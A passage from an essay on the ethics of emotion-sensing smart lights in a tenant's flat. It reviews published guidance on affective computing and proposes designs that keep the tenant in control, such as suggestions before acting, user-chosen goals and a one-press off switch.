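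She may also be overriding the lights out of habit. Someone who rejects unfamiliar light at once may never find out that she would have enjoyed it. With her permission, the company could start some evenings dim and others bright, in random order, and let her adjust the lights freely. If she ends up at the same brightness either way, she probably prefers it. If she mostly leaves the lights as she found them, inertia explains much of her behaviour, and the overrides may partly reflect what she was used to before she moved in.

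Reducing overrides is a good aim only if the software does it by making the lights suit her better. A stiffer switch or a slower fade would also reduce them, so the company should never reward the software for fewer overrides alone.

The engineer's proposal has another weakness. Nadia's score fell by 12% while she had a switch to turn the lights up whenever she liked, so the result doesn't show what would happen without one. She may have been calmer partly because she knew she could use the switch, and her score might rise if it were removed.

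### What the published guidance covers

Cowie starts with the good that affective computing, the design of machines that detect or influence emotions, might do. Making people feel better is a moral goal with a long history, and he thinks those who see no value in it should say so openly. He also reports a principle from Baumann and Döring that emotion-oriented systems shouldn't do anything their users don't or can't endorse as autonomous people. Baumann and Döring were mainly concerned with how systems use information about emotions, but their principle applies well to lights. The engineer's proposal violates it because Nadia doesn't endorse a switch that doesn't respond to her.

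The principle is less clear about the ordinary dimmings. Nadia endorses the system in general but rejects three of its actions a day. If the principle requires her to endorse every action, almost no learning system could pass. If it requires her to endorse the system only once, it adds little to the agreement she gave in March. A workable reading would require her general approval and give her an easy way to reject particular actions.

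*An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) divides responsibility between the developer, who must show that the system works, and the operator, who is responsible for how it is used. It requires the system to do more good than harm to the person whose emotions it reads. The lighting company's profits and a landlord's higher rents therefore can't count toward justifying Nadia's annoyance.

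Ong also requires operators to state a purpose in advance and to keep checking whether the system achieves it. He warns that they may be tempted to assume a system works rather than pay for surveys. Without Nadia's evening ratings, the company would have reported a 12% improvement and looked no further. Ong's test would show that the intended benefit hasn't appeared. But his framework covers emotion recognition, so its rules on consent and opting out mostly concern data. It offers less help to someone who is happy for the lights to read her pulse but wants to stop them from acting on it.

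In *Opacity, Transparency, and the Ethics of Affective Computing*, Kumar, Aijaz and colleagues (2023) describe a further drawback of monitoring that neither mood ratings nor override counts would show. They call people "opaque" when others can't easily read their inner states, and argue that this protects autonomy because it lets people decide whom to tell about their feelings. If a technology reduces opacity without bringing a substantial benefit, they see reasonable grounds to change or reject it. By that test the company should offer Nadia lights that work without a wristband, since her readings have brought her no clear benefit. The argument is weaker if the data never leaves her flat, because then nobody else learns how she feels.

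The engineering association IEEE published *Affective Computing*, a chapter that gives a committee's views rather than the association's. It recommends that systems nudge only people who have explicitly opted in, and that people be able to tell a nudge meant to help them from one that exploits them. The committee also wants designers to log how users respond and to study whether nudging infantilizes them. Nadia's overrides would appear in such a log, but the committee doesn't say how much weight they should have. The question of infantilizing people deserves more attention than it gets, because a tenant who stops touching her switch may be content or may have given up deciding for herself.

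The chapter is more permissive about deception. It generally accepts deception that benefits the person deceived, provided that designers justify it, an outside authority approves it, and users opt in. Without these conditions, an operator convinced that calm is good for people could justify almost any trick.

In June 2024 the IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard for systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. Its scope is broad enough to include lights that track stress or focus. Its stated purpose is to maximize human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. Flourishing is a better target than a stress score, but an operator still has to decide what flourishing consists of and what to do when someone declines it.

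A companion document, IEEE (2026) 7014.1, was approved in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants and the like, so it would apply to Nadia's lights only if they were part of such a product. The Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarizes its 29 recommendations, which include designing for wellbeing instead of time spent in the app. The lab's Andrew McStay chaired the group that wrote the recommendations, so the summary is not independent. A company that followed them would not try to keep Nadia hooked, but it could still ignore her switch out of a sincere wish to calm her.

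### Design choices that leave the decision with her

**Suggesting before acting.** The system could ask before it dims the lights, but 30 questions a day would be a nuisance. It could instead act by itself only for the kinds of change Nadia usually accepts. For example, it might begin with suggestions, act by itself once she has accepted nine out of ten, and return to suggestions after two overrides in a week. At three overrides a day, it would return to suggestions within the first day. This approach loses some of the benefit of acting unnoticed, but it limits how long the system can keep repeating a mistake.

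Occupants could set the system's goals themselves. Nadia may not care about her stress score, but waking at four in the morning bothers her, so she could make better sleep the goal and choose how to measure it. She could also tell the system to leave her alone for two hours when she is angry or grieving. The company would still influence her through the list of goals it offers, so the list should include ordinary lighting with no goal.

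**An easy off switch.** Steinert and Friedrich note that researchers have called for users to have a veto over semi-autonomous brain-computer interfaces, and think the idea is worth considering for devices that affect emotions. For Nadia, a veto means a wall switch that turns the system off with one press, leaves her with normal light and keeps the system off until she changes it. If the lights dim again five minutes after each override, her three overrides may be the same objection repeated. Using the switch shouldn't affect her rent or require an explanation.

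One answer is to let the person judge the benefit afterwards. At the end of the trial, Nadia could take a break from the lights, as Marta could from her lamp, and then use her records to decide whether to keep the lights. The measurements would inform her decision but not override it, and she might find that she likes something she resisted at first.

But a system can win approval by changing the person, as in the example of the program that led Bob to believe conspiracy theories. A company that forced dim light on Nadia for a year couldn't justify it by saying she no longer minds. Her later approval can confirm permission she gave beforehand, but shouldn't replace permission she never gave. She may also approve of only part of what the system does. If, according to her records, she was glad of the dimming after ten at night but turned it off at almost every other time, she could run the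 late dimming from a timer, without a wristband.
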